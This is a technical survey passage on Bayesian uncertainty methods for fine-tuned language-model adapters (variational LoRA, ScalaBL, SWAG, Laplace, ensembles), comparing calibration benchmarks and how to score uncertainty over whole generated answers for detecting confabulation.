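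For linear models with Gaussian noise, ensemble members are exact posterior samples if each one is trained on labels with fresh noise added and pulled toward its own random draw from the prior. Ordinary ensembles skip both steps. Their members still disagree when the networks are large, because large networks have many minima, but how often training ends at a given minimum depends on the optimizer as well as on the posterior. An ensemble is therefore better seen as a rough sample of the posterior's peaks that doesn't show how wide each peak is.

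### The variational objective

Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions q(w), usually Gaussians, and adjusts their means and variances until q is as close as possible to the posterior. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[ln q(w) − ln p(w)], which is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Nobody can compute the distance to the posterior directly, but Bayes' rule gives an identity that avoids the problem:

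ln p(D) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ p(w | D))

ELBO(q) = E_q[ln p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w))

The left side of the first line does not depend on q, so raising the evidence lower bound (ELBO) brings q closer to the posterior by the same amount.

The first term of the ELBO is the log-probability of the training data, averaged over weights drawn from q. On its own, it would shrink q to a single point at the best fit. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the prior. For one weight with mean μ and standard deviation σ under q, and a prior with mean zero and standard deviation s, the penalty is

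KL = ln(s/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/(2s²) − ½

This grows without limit as σ approaches zero, so q keeps some width. At the best width, narrowing q further would increase the penalty more than it improves the fit. If the loss is quadratic, this gives the one-weight model a standard deviation of 0.24, the same as the Laplace approximation.

To train μ and σ, the program draws a random number ε from a standard Gaussian at each step, sets w = μ + σε and runs the network. Since w is now a simple function of μ and σ, ordinary backpropagation can adjust both.

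Two common shortcuts change the result. The first treats the weights as independent. If two weights have a posterior correlation of 0.9, the best independent Gaussian gives each of them only 44 percent of its true standard deviation. The second multiplies the KL term by a constant β. When the data term is an average over training examples, the exact objective requires β to be one divided by the number of examples. For the one-weight model with 100 examples, β should therefore be 0.01, and raising it to 0.1 would widen the standard deviation from 0.24 to 0.62. In practice researchers tune β, so the amount of disagreement partly reflects their choice, as it reflects the prior precision in a Laplace approximation.

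### Variational adapters

BLoB, short for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation by Backpropagation, brought this objective to LoRA in 2024. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, write its weights as

W_new = W + B(M + S ∘ E)

Here M contains the mean of each entry of the adapter matrix A, S contains the standard deviations, E is a matrix of fresh random numbers, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. B is not random. Each training step uses one draw of E, and prediction averages over ten draws. Learning S makes the adapter about 40 percent larger, which adds 1.6 million numbers for the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5.

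Their own method, ScalaBL, makes far less of the adapter random:

W_new = W + B · diag(s) · A

The vector s has one random entry for each of the adapter's r ranks. At rank 8 the method adds only 912 trainable numbers to the same model, and 456 random numbers determine each version of the model. All versions adjust each layer in the same eight directions and differ only in the size of the adjustment in each direction. Even with this restriction, ScalaBL's calibration was similar to BLoB's, with an ECE of 0.050 compared with 0.040 on ARC-Challenge, and 0.036 compared with 0.051 on the medium-sized Winogrande.

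*Bayesian-LoRA* controls the randomness in A and in B through a small random matrix U for each, which has 9 rows and 9 columns in the main experiments. Learned projections expand U to the size of the adapter matrix, and the method then adds Gaussian noise. A normalizing flow, which is a learned invertible transformation, allows the distribution of U to take shapes other than a Gaussian. The objective has three terms:

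E_q[ln p(D | w)] − KL(q(U) ‖ p(U)) − (D_w/2)(λ² − 1 − 2 ln λ)

The KL term is summed over all the matrices U. In the last term, D_w is the number of adapter weights and λ is the size of the added noise relative to the prior (in the Laplace formulas, λ is the prior precision). This term is zero at λ = 1 and increases as the noise shrinks, so it acts on the noise as the KL term acts on U. Removing the flow lowered accuracy on OpenBookQA from 81.6 to 79.0 percent but hardly changed the ECE.

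### Noise around a trained network

Dropout helps prevent overfitting by setting a random fraction of a network's internal values to zero at each training step and scaling up the rest to compensate. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on when the model answers questions, runs the model several times and averages the predictions. Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that training with dropout can be read as variational inference, with a distribution q in which parts of the network are randomly present or absent.

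That reading requires a network trained with dropout, which teaches it to give steady predictions on familiar inputs whichever parts are missing. In a network trained without dropout, removing parts can disrupt answers to familiar and unfamiliar questions alike, and training never fitted the implied q to any data. Adding noise to a pretrained model's activations raises the same concern. Developers now pretrain most large language models without dropout. Researchers can still use dropout within the adapters during fine-tuning, but then it varies only the adapters' correction to the pretrained model.

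SWAG, short for stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian, uses the fact that training with a constant learning rate does not settle at a minimum. Each small batch of examples pushes the weights in a slightly different direction, so they keep moving around the minimum. SWAG saves the weights at regular intervals, usually once per pass through the data, and computes their mean and the variance of each weight. It also keeps the last K deviations from the mean, often 20, which capture some of the correlations between weights. It then draws new versions from

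N( w̄, ½ [ V + R Rᵀ/(K − 1) ] )

where w̄ is the mean, V is the diagonal matrix of variances and the columns of R are the saved deviations. The cost is small for adapters, at about 0.3 GB for 20 deviations of 3.8 million weights each. However, the width depends on how training was set up. Near a minimum, doubling the learning rate roughly doubles the variance, although the data are the same.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, start from a trained adapter. They use a singular value decomposition to write B as U · diag(d) · Vᵀ, where the entries of d measure how strongly B amplifies each of its r directions. They then replace B with U · diag(d) and A with VᵀA, which leaves the product BA unchanged. Finally, they add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/d_i to row i of the new A. Dividing by d_i cancels the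 amplification, so the noise has the same size σ in every direction that the adapter can reach.

The only remaining choice is σ, and Shi and colleagues look for the largest value that changes the average negative log-likelihood on 500 training examples by no more than 0.3 percent. They use a binary search of up to five rounds, which doesn't require gradients. With the same batch size, the search took 1,203 seconds on Winogrande-small, where fine-tuning took 338, and 1,452 seconds on the larger BoolQ, where fine-tuning took 6,489.

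They prove that the search is equivalent to variational inference if the loss is convex near the trained weights and the prior is wide and centered on those weights. For every weight on the KL term, some tolerance then gives the same σ. But the theorem does not show which tolerance corresponds to the exact Bayesian objective, so the 0.3 percent tolerance is a convention that worked well in experiments. Because the prior is centered on the trained weights, it also already depends on the data.

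The one-weight model shows how much these conventions matter.

| Method | Standard deviation, 100 examples | Standard deviation, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation | 0.24 | 0.025 |
| Variational training with the exact β | 0.24 | 0.025 |
| Deep ensemble | 0 | 0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout at a rate of 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| SWAG, learning rate 0.1 and batches of 4 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Training-Free Bayesianization, tolerance 0.3% | 0.14 | 0.14 |

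Only the Laplace approximation and variational training become more certain as the data grow. With fixed settings, the last three methods give the same spread however much the model has learned. They may still detect unfamiliar inputs in a real network, because training makes predictions steady on inputs that resemble the training data, and noise of a fixed size can have a larger effect on other inputs. The overall level of disagreement is then a poor measure of how much the model has learned, but differences in disagreement between questions may still be informative.

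### One solution or several

All of these methods except ensembles sample around a single trained solution. Suppose that in every fine-tuning example the correct option is both the longest one and the only one that contains a number. An adapter could fit the data perfectly by learning to pick either the longest option or the one with a number. On a new question where these two rules conflict, small changes to a length-based adapter will mostly produce other length-based adapters, which agree with each other. An ensemble can contain both kinds of adapter, and their disagreement would show that the data did not determine which rule is correct.

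Independent training may find several solutions but does not guarantee it. If a rule based on length is easier to learn, every ensemble member may adopt it, and the shared pretrained weights make such agreement more likely.

In Samplawski and colleagues' benchmark, samples around one solution often outperformed ensembles. But on their measures, an overconfident model improves mainly by becoming less confident. Ten overconfident adapters that usually agree are still overconfident when averaged, whereas BLoB and similar methods can spread their predictions out. The benchmark therefore does not show which kind of sample is better for detecting missing knowledge.

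### Calibration in Bayesian Adaptation Gym

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, published by Samplawski and colleagues in June 2026, is the broadest comparison of these methods. Four of its five authors also developed ScalaBL, so it is not fully independent. Besides the text models, it covers Qwen3 versions with 2 to 8 billion weights that also accept images. Each method used rank-8 adapters, usually 5,000 training steps, and four random seeds. The ensembles had ten members, and the other sampling methods used ten draws.

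The table shows the ECE for the models with 8 billion weights. SLAKE contains yes-or-no questions about radiology images, and MathVerse contains mathematics problems with diagrams.

| Method | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Winogrande-small | Winogrande-large | SLAKE | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.079 | 0.056 | 0.227 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.439 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.126 | 0.058 | 0.032 | 0.097 |
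| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.079 | 0.060 | 0.225 | 0.053 | 0.106 | 0.407 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.065 | 0.057 | 0.198 | 0.052 | 0.082 | 0.222 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.429 | 0.071 | 0.189 | 0.023 | 0.109 | 0.069 |
| BLoB | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.108 | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.171 |
| ScalaBL | 0.036 | 0.026 | 0.125 | 0.023 | 0.037 | 0.153 |
| Training-Free Bayesianization | 0.065 | 0.041 | 0.199 | 0.041 | 0.081 | 0.364 |

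No method is consistently best. BLoB and ScalaBL are the most reliable Bayesian methods, but temperature scaling ranks first on two of the six datasets and close to first on several others. Temperature scaling also needs only one run of the model per question, whereas the sampling methods need ten. Monte Carlo dropout performs almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning.

A model can also have a low ECE without having learned the task. On Winogrande-small, BLoB gave the smallest Qwen3 model an ECE of 0.016, compared with 0.401 for ordinary fine-tuning. But its accuracy on this two-option task was only 50.1 percent, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 57.4 percent. The BLoB model was well calibrated because it gave both options nearly equal probability on every question.

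The ranking changes again with larger models. In the ScalaBL paper, Samplawski and colleagues tested a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights. An ensemble of only three adapters had the lowest ECE on four of six tasks, while Laplace-LoRA ran out of memory on an 80 GB processor. On the medium-sized Winogrande, the ensemble's ECE was 0.050, against 0.062 for BLoB and 0.071 for ordinary fine-tuning. With 7 billion weights, BLoB had done better on the same task, with an ECE of 0.051 against the ensemble's 0.137. Larger models were better calibrated to begin with, so there was less overconfidence to correct.

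Shi and colleagues ran experiments on Llama 3.1 8B that help explain where BLoB's advantage comes from. They tested BLoB's learned means without sampling, and also replaced its learned variances with noise from their own search.

| ECE | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Winogrande-medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.164 | 0.098 | 0.138 |
| BLoB's means, no sampling | 0.124 | 0.064 | 0.094 |
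| BLoB | 0.054 | 0.029 | 0.043 |
| BLoB's means with noise from the search | 0.065 | 0.027 | 0.038 |

Between a third and a half of BLoB's improvement remains when the model predicts with a single set of weights, so that part comes from training with noise rather than from disagreement between sampled versions of the model. The rest requires sampling, but one noise level for the whole model works about as well as more than a million learned variances. At least on these tasks, the detailed shape of the posterior seems to matter little as long as the weights vary by a suitable amount.

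The benchmark does not cover *Bayesian-LoRA*, whose experiments give mixed results. On Llama 2 and Winogrande-small, it lowered the ECE from 0.308 to 0.049, but its negative log-likelihood was 0.79, worse than both BLoB's 0.63 and the 0.69 of blind guessing. Training also used label smoothing, which replaces the target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one and so discourages extreme confidence on its own. In the tests on unfamiliar subjects, the paper's figures for ordinary fine-tuning are identical to those that Yang and colleagues published in 2023. This suggests that the baseline had no label smoothing, so the smoothing may account for some of the difference.

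The method did better on longer answers. On competition mathematics problems with written-out reasoning, it lowered the ECE of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights from 0.090 to 0.063. Temperature scaling lowered it only to 0.089, and a Laplace approximation to 0.071. Inference with four samples took 2.8 times as long as with a single adapter.

### Unfamiliar inputs

To see how the methods did on unfamiliar subjects, Samplawski and colleagues trained adapters on OpenBookQA and tested them on five subjects from MMLU, as earlier work on Laplace-LoRA had done. In physics, where the 8-billion-weight model was about 57 percent accurate, ordinary fine-tuning had an ECE of 0.310. The ensemble lowered it to 0.282, BLoB to 0.223 and ScalaBL to 0.219. Temperature scaling lowered it to 0.169, even though the temperature was set on OpenBookQA, and it beat BLoB in four of the five subjects. Laplace-LoRA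 did best in physics, at 0.121, and also in chemistry and computer science.

These results are less impressive than they look, because a method that is underconfident on easy questions will seem well calibrated on hard ones. On the model with 14 billion weights, Laplace-LoRA answered 94.7 percent of the OpenBookQA questions correctly but had an ECE of 0.152. Only 5.3 percent of the answers were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.053 of that, and most of the error must be underconfidence. On chemistry questions, where accuracy fell to 66.7 percent, the same underconfidence gave Laplace-LoRA the lowest ECE of all the methods.

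In a second test, Samplawski and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the SLAKE radiology images. At the highest level, ordinary fine-tuning still gave low predictive entropy on wrong answers. BLoB, ScalaBL, Training-Free Bayesianization and Laplace-LoRA gave much higher entropy, but so did temperature scaling. They reported this entropy only for wrong answers, so it is unclear whether it distinguishes wrong answers from right ones.

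Only the experiment on active learning, in which a model selects its next training examples, used mutual information directly. The task was to match a plotted curve to one of four equations. Each method started with ten labeled examples and repeatedly added the ten highest-scoring examples from 1,000 random candidates. The Bayesian methods scored candidates by mutual information, and the others by predictive entropy. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA reached a lower negative log-likelihood than ordinary fine-tuning, and ScalaBL did best.

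This is the benchmark's strongest result for Bayesian adapters, but better selection is only one possible explanation. Each method also made its own predictions on the test questions, so a method that overfits less on a few dozen examples would have had an advantage even if the examples were chosen at random. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that ScalaBL did well because its small random subspace limits overfitting.

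## What does it take to score a whole generated answer?

Nearly all the calibration results for Bayesian adapters concern single-token answers. For these, one run of each version of the model gives the probability of every option, so the formulas for predictive entropy and mutual information apply directly. A made-up birthday is several tokens long and has no fixed list of options. Llama 2's 32,000-token vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁵ strings of ten tokens, which is too many to sum over, so a detector has to estimate both quantities from a few generated answers.

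### Keeping the weights fixed for a whole answer

For a string of tokens, averaging over versions of the model can mean two different things. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, distinguish between averaging the probabilities of whole answers and averaging the next-token probabilities at every step:

whole answers: p̄(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ Πₜ p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x, wₘ)

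token by token: p̄(y | x) = Πₜ (1/M) Σₘ p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x, wₘ)

Suppose one version always gives a birthday as "3 July" and another always gives "15 June". Averaging over whole answers gives each date a probability of one half. Averaging token by token makes "3" and "15" equally likely as the day. If each version then gives its own month regardless of the day, "July" and "June" are equally likely after either day, so half of the generated dates are "3 June" or "15 July", which neither version would produce on its own.

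The Bayesian view assumes that a single unknown setting of the weights produces the entire answer, so only the average over whole answers is consistent with it. A program that follows this view draws one setting of the weights, keeps it fixed until the answer ends, and then draws another.

Token-by-token averaging can still produce better text. Malinin and Gales trained ten translation models from scratch and found that this averaging gave slightly better English-German translations, scoring 30.1 against 29.9 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation. In speech recognition, it lowered the word error rate from 4.5 to 4.2 percent.

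### Estimating entropy and disagreement

Suppose a program generates N answers, each from a randomly chosen version, and computes the probability of every answer under all M versions. If wₙ is the version that produced answer yₙ, the estimates are

predictive entropy ≈ −(1/N) Σₙ ln p̄(yₙ | x)

mutual information ≈ (1/N) Σₙ [ ln p(yₙ | x, wₙ) − ln p̄(yₙ | x) ]

Here p̄ is the average over whole answers. Both estimates are correct on average for the M versions, but they are noisy when N is small. They also underestimate the full posterior's value on average, because a few versions cannot show all the disagreement among the weights that the posterior allows.

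Ensembles usually generate text token by token, so Malinin and Gales also consider a shortcut that adds up the mutual information for each next token along a generated answer, without needing separate answers from each version. They point out that this sum doesn't converge to the true mutual information, however many answers one generates. In the birthday example, the two versions disagree completely about the day and again about the month, so the shortcut gives 2 ln 2, or 1.39 nats, while the true value is 0.69. The error arises because the version that answers "15 June" keeps its full weight after the answer has begun with "3", which that version would never have generated. Weighting each version by the probability it gave to the answer so far removes the error.

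Their preferred alternative is reverse mutual information, the average of ln p̄(y | x) − ln p(y | x, w) over answers drawn from p̄. It avoids this error and needs answers only from the combined model. Unlike mutual information, it has no upper limit, and adding it to the versions' average entropy does not give predictive entropy. For the three confidently disagreeing versions in the first section's example, reverse mutual information is 1.98 nats and mutual information is 0.99 nats.

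Answer length causes another bias, because longer answers tend to have higher entropy. Malinin and Gales divide every measure by the number of tokens, which makes answers of different lengths comparable but can hide uncertainty about a single fact. If a model gives every possible birthday equal probability, it has 5.9 nats of uncertainty about the date, but this becomes only 0.3 nats per token in a 20-token sentence. They also generate answers by beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial answers at each step, and weight the finished answers by probability. Their estimates therefore leave out all the answers that the search dropped.

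In their tests, the length-normalized negative log-probability of the output under the combined model was a better sign of a bad output than any measure of disagreement. They measured how well each score ranked outputs by quality, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. For English-German translation, the negative log-probability reached 45.8 and the best measure of disagreement reached 28.9. For clearly recorded speech, the figures were 65.9 and 61.0.

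The order reversed when the English-German system received French sentences. The models confidently copied the French into the output, so predictive entropy was lower than on normal input and its AUROC for recognizing the French was at most 0.27. Reverse mutual information, which measures disagreement among the models, reached about 0.80. Disagreement therefore helped detect input unlike anything in the training data, but questions about unknown facts rarely differ from that data so clearly.

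### Differences in wording

Two versions of the model can also express the same fact in different words. If one always writes "3 July" and the other always writes "July 3", their mutual information is ln 2, as high as if they had named different dates. Grouping answers by meaning before computing the entropies keeps differences in wording from raising the score. Mutual information between the weights and the meaning can never exceed mutual information between the weights and the exact words, so a score based on strings can overstate how much the versions differ in meaning.

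Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, account for both differences in wording and the unlimited number of possible answers. They train several adapters with different settings and record the probability each adapter assigns to every partial answer. They then use the same adapters to determine which completed answers mean the same thing. They also track the probability each adapter assigns to answers the search did not write out.

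If an adapter gives 0.55 to ways of writing 3 July and 0.15 to other completed dates, the remaining 0.30 could belong to any date, so its probability for 3 July is between 0.55 and 0.85. The model commits to a meaning only if that meaning's lowest lower bound across the adapters is above every other meaning's highest upper bound. An incomplete search can therefore only make the model commit less often. Adding adapters can also only widen the bounds, so a system with ten adapters will commit less often than one with five of them.

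### Counting passes and memory

Suppose Llama 2 with 7 billion weights answers a question in 20 tokens. Generating the answer takes 20 forward passes through the network, one per token. Another version of the model can compute the probability of that answer in a single pass, because it can process all the tokens at once. The table compares generating ten answers from one model with several ways of using five versions. It assumes two bytes for each frozen weight and four bytes for each of the roughly 6 million adapter weights that Yang and colleagues trained.

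| Answers | Passes to generate | Passes to score | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 from one model | 200 | 0 | 14 GB |
| 10 from each of 5 full copies | 1,000 | 200 | 70 GB |
| 10 from each of 5 adapters | 1,000 | 200 | 14.12 GB |
| 10 from each of 5 draws that share one adapter's matrices, as in ScalaBL | 1,000 | 200 | 14.02 GB |
| 2 from each of 5 adapters | 200 | 40 | 14.12 GB |

Each of the 50 answers has to go through the four versions that did not generate it, which takes 200 scoring passes. As the last row shows, a weight-space method can generate no more text than ordinary sampling by spreading the same ten answers over five versions. However, two answers per version give little information about the uncertainty within each one.

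Generating the answers takes most of the time. According to *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026), scoring finished answers takes much less computation, and so does grouping them by meaning, which uses a much smaller model. But the number of comparisons grows quickly, because semantic entropy may compare every pair of answers (*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, 2026). That means 45 comparisons for 10 answers and 1,225 for 50. A detector that uses only the token probabilities of the original answer needs no extra generation.

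Adapters also save time when a program runs several versions of the model at once. *Soft Specialists* (2026) explains that all members of an adapter ensemble can share the frozen model and apply their low-rank corrections in one batch. Versions made by adding noise to all the weights can't share the model this way. A program can recreate the noise from a stored seed and run one version after another in 14 GB, but running five at once requires five sets of full-size matrices.

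The table omits the computation and memory needed for the prompt. Each version has to process the prompt separately and store the intermediate results, which take about 0.5 MB per token in Llama 2. For a 500-token prompt, five versions need 1.3 GB to store these results, about ten times as much as the adapters take.

Laplace approximations with linearized prediction are harder to extend to free text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens instead of four answer options, the covariance of the logits has about a billion entries at every token. Drawing new logits from it at each step would also in effect change the weights mid-answer. A program can avoid both problems by drawing one set of weights for the whole answer and computing only the resulting first-order change in the logits, which takes a few times as much computation as an ordinary forward pass.

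### Measured costs

*Bayesian-LoRA* reports measured costs relative to a single ordinary adapter, for Llama 2 on the medium-sized Winogrande.

| Method | Training time | Peak memory | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, 4 runs | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Ensemble of 3 adapters | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| BLoB, 4 samples | 1.11 | 0.95 | 6.3 |
| Laplace, last layer | 1.05 | 1.002 | 1.9 |
| Laplace, all adapters | 1.12 | 1.004 | 4.4 |
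| Bayesian-LoRA, 2 samples | 1.23 | 1.003 | 1.5 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, 4 samples | 1.23 | 1.003 | 2.8 |

Some of these figures depend on the implementation. An ensemble needs three times the memory only if all its members train at once, and dropout doesn't inherently require four times the training. The inference times are for one-token answers, so they don't include the time needed to generate longer text. They still show that most of the extra computing time for a Bayesian adapter comes after training, each time someone asks a question.

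### Uncertainty-Aware Decoding

Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, used a posterior over weights while generating free text. Minimum Bayes risk decoding generates a set of candidate outputs and keeps the one most similar, on average, to the others. Daheim and colleagues generate the candidates with several versions of the model instead of one.

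The experiments used IVON, a variational method that takes hardly more computation than ordinary training, to learn a Gaussian posterior with independent weights. The four versions of the model were either four draws from one posterior or the means of four separate training runs. To choose the output, one method pools the candidates from all four versions and compares every pair, while another compares candidates only within each version's own set.

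For a fair test, each method used the same number of comparisons between candidates. Pooling 10 candidates from each of four versions of the model requires 1,600 comparisons, as does taking 40 candidates from one model. On a task that turns restaurant data into sentences, the four pooled versions took 5,880 seconds and the single model took 6,226, so varying the weights did not slow decoding.

The table shows results for Gemma 2B with fine-tuned adapters. LaBSE compares the meaning of a translation with that of its source, and FactCC checks news summaries for consistency with the article. Higher is better on all three measures.

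| Method | BLEU, English-German | LaBSE, English-German | FactCC, news summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, ordinary training | 19.93 | 83.47 | 27.50 |
| One model, mean of the posterior | 19.73 | 83.51 | 23.56 |
| Four draws, pooled | 20.89 | 84.01 | 26.07 |
| Four draws, separate sets | 21.08 | 83.96 | 27.50 |
| Four training runs, pooled | 21.24 | 84.20 | 27.40 |
| Four training runs, separate sets | 21.20 | 84.04 | 32.86 |

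Translation improved modestly with either source of model versions. The evidence on hallucination is weaker. Summaries from four posterior draws were more consistent than those from the posterior mean, but no more consistent than those from an ordinarily trained model. Only separate training runs with separate candidate sets clearly did better than that model. Both measures also test faithfulness to a supplied text, whereas confabulation involves facts the model has to supply itself.

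For translation models trained from scratch, pooling four models drawn from one posterior did not consistently beat a single model with the same budget. With beam search on English-German, the pooled draws scored 27.52 BLEU and the single model 27.53, while pooling four separate training runs scored 28.99. Daheim and colleagues found that the gains from pooling rose with the diversity of the models' outputs. Yet in the fine-tuning experiments, they got better results by shrinking the posterior's variances by a factor of 100 before decoding, so the models that worked best for generating text were much more alike than draws from the learned posterior would have been.

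They also tested abstention on German-English translation. The model withheld a translation if its candidates had little in common, and they judged the method by the quality of the remaining translations. With randomly sampled candidates, a single model already did well, and several versions of it did somewhat better. With beam search, which produces very similar candidates, a single model failed completely and several separately trained versions worked much better. A confabulation detector would normally use random sampling, where varying the weights helped less. They did not test whether the method withholds made-up answers to factual questions.

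### The largest models

The size of the models that researchers have tested depends mainly on how many weights vary.

| What varies | Largest model in the cited studies | Output at that size |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, in separate training runs or a variational posterior | 261 million weights (Daheim and colleagues) | Translations |
| Adapters: ensembles, dropout, BLoB, ScalaBL | 32 billion (Samplawski and colleagues) | One answer token |
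| Adapters: Laplace, Bayesian-LoRA | 30 billion, about 3 billion of them active per token (*Bayesian-LoRA*) | Written mathematics solutions |
| Adapters: Training-Free Bayesianization | 8 billion (Shi and colleagues) | One answer token |

Laplace-LoRA has to compute derivatives through the network even when it answers a question, so Samplawski and colleagues could not run it on their 32-billion-weight model, even with the frozen weights compressed to 8 bits and questions processed one at a time. They list the restriction to multiple-choice questions as a limitation of their own work and of earlier work on Bayesian adapters.

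### Curvature of the pretrained weights

Researchers studying the influence of training data have computed the curvature that a Laplace approximation requires, and for much larger models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) estimated how adding a given text to the training data would change a model's output, for models with up to 52 billion weights. The calculation multiplies a gradient by (G + λI)⁻¹, where G is the same kind of curvature matrix that the Laplace approximation inverts to get its covariance.

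Their method, EK-FAC, starts from the two Kronecker factors of each layer. It keeps the directions these factors define but remeasures the curvature along each one from the exact gradients. A layer with M inputs and P outputs then needs M/P + P/M + 1 stored numbers per weight. For 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, that is 5.25 numbers, so 10 billion such weights would need 210 GB at four bytes per number. For their largest models, they saved memory by splitting each layer's matrix into blocks.

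Drawing weights from the corresponding Gaussian would take little extra mathematics. One would divide a random number for each direction by the square root of the sum of that direction's curvature and λ, then rotate the result back into the original weight coordinates. But λ would have to represent a prior, whereas in the influence work it is a damping constant. One would also have to multiply the average curvature by the amount of training data.

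Grosse and colleagues also limited the approximation to the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately, and treated all other weights, including those in attention, as fixed. The perceptron layers are a sensible place to look for uncertainty about facts, because they contain most of the weights and earlier research had located factual knowledge in them.

Later work still uses EK-FAC to trace the influence of training data. *Usable XAI* (2024) applied it to open models with up to 13 billion weights, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) again restricts it to selected perceptron layers. Nobody seems to have used an EK-FAC estimate for a multi-billion-weight model as a posterior for scoring generated text. Each draw from that posterior would change full-size weight matrices, so the computing resources needed to answer a question would be closer to those for full copies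 of the model than to those for adapters.

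## Does disagreement among fine-tuned copies reflect what the pretrained model lacks?

Most Bayesian methods for large models vary only an adapter's weights, but a language model learns most of its facts in pretraining. The small fine-tuning sets in the Laplace-LoRA experiments mention almost none of the people, places and dates that users ask about, so it is unclear whether disagreement between adapters is related to gaps in the pretraining text.

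### Two different posteriors

Let D_pre be the pretraining text, D_ft the fine-tuning data, W₀ the pretrained weights and θ the adapter weights. The posterior that would express what pretraining left undetermined is

p(W | D_pre) ∝ p(D_pre | W) · p(W)

An adapter method approximates a different one:

p(θ | D_ft, W₀) ∝ p(D_ft | W₀, θ) · p(θ)

The second formula depends on the pretraining text only through W₀, a single fixed setting of the pretrained weights. Suppose two settings fit the text equally well, but one leads to the answer "3 July" and the other to "15 June". The developer trained and released only one, so the adapter posterior leaves out the other.

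The chain rule for mutual information shows what is missing. For an answer y,

I(y; W₀, θ) = I(y; W₀) + I(y; θ | W₀)

The term I(y; W₀) is the disagreement between possible pretrained models, after averaging each one over its adapters. The term I(y; θ | W₀) is the disagreement between adapters that share a pretrained model. An adapter ensemble estimates only the second term, and only for one pretrained model.

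Disagreement between adapters can still reveal gaps in the fine-tuning data. If a hospital trains several adapters on its own drug codes, they may well disagree about the rare codes, for the same reason that separately pretrained models might disagree about an obscure birthday.

*BaLoRA* (2026), a method that makes part of each adapter random, splits the variance of the predictions into two parts. It labels the part due to the adapter weights epistemic and the part due to the base model, whose weights are held fixed, aleatoric. Under these labels, uncertainty caused by a gap in the pretraining text counts as aleatoric, even though more text could remove it.

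### Why adapters might disagree anyway

Some researchers nevertheless expect adapters to reveal missing knowledge. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* treats high mutual information between adapters as a sign that the model has not yet resolved a token. Manchingal and colleagues write that independently fine-tuned adapters disagree exactly where there is little evidence. A plausible explanation is that many parts of the pretrained network support a well-learned answer, so small weight changes don't alter it. A made-up answer may have only weak support, which one adapter happens to strengthen and another to weaken.

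How much this helps depends on how weakly the frozen model supports its made-up date. Suppose fine-tuning changes the difference between the logits of two dates by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. If one date's logit is only 0.2 higher in the frozen model, about 34 percent of adapters will reverse the order. But the frozen model then gives the two dates relative probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, so sampling it a few times will probably produce both. If the made-up date's logit is 4 higher, practically no adapter will reverse the order. As with Laplace approximations, adapters therefore help only if fine-tuning disturbs made-up answers more than equally confident true ones.

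Manchingal and colleagues designed their five adapters to vary widely, with different ranks, learning rates, modified matrices and resampled versions of the training data. The paper describes the result as a sensitivity analysis over fine-tuning choices. On questions about a supplied passage, the system committed to an answer 31 to 48 percent of the time, depending on the base model. When given a wrong passage instead, it committed only 4 to 8 percent of the time. On trivia questions without a passage, the answers it committed to were 19 to 39 percentage points more accurate than its best guesses overall.

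The trivia result is more relevant because there the model has to supply the facts itself. But it does not show that disagreement was responsible, because the system also declines to commit when the adapters agree perfectly but each splits its probability evenly between two answers. On the trivia questions, the adapters' mutual information detected Gemma's errors less well than the entropy of their averaged prediction.

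In another experiment, Manchingal and colleagues gave harmful requests to five adapters fine-tuned on conversational questions. With Gemma 2 as the base model, the system committed to an answer on 97 percent of the harmful requests, compared with 38 percent of ordinary instructions, and its answers to the harmful requests were refusals. They attribute the adapters' agreement to the base model's safety training, which all five inherited. A falsehood learned in pretraining could survive fine-tuning in the same way.

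### Visible and invisible uncertainty

To find out how much shared training matters, one can compare models that share all of it to models that share none. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) makes this comparison using a measure based on next-token loss, the negative log-likelihood of the token that actually came next.

Even a perfect predictor has some loss, because the preceding text rarely determines the next token. This minimum is the irreducible loss, E, and any loss above it is reducible, meaning a better model could avoid it. For a calibrated model, reducible loss equals the information about the next token that is in the context but missing from the prediction, so it can be treated as the model's epistemic uncertainty. Correcting the probabilities of 45 public models lowered their loss by less than 0.34 percent, which supports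 the assumption of calibration, although small gains from particular corrections don't rule out a larger calibration error.

They then combine S models into a pool by averaging the log-probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one. If L̄ is the average loss of the individual models and L_pool the loss of the pool, then

L̄ − E = (L̄ − L_pool) + (L_pool − E)

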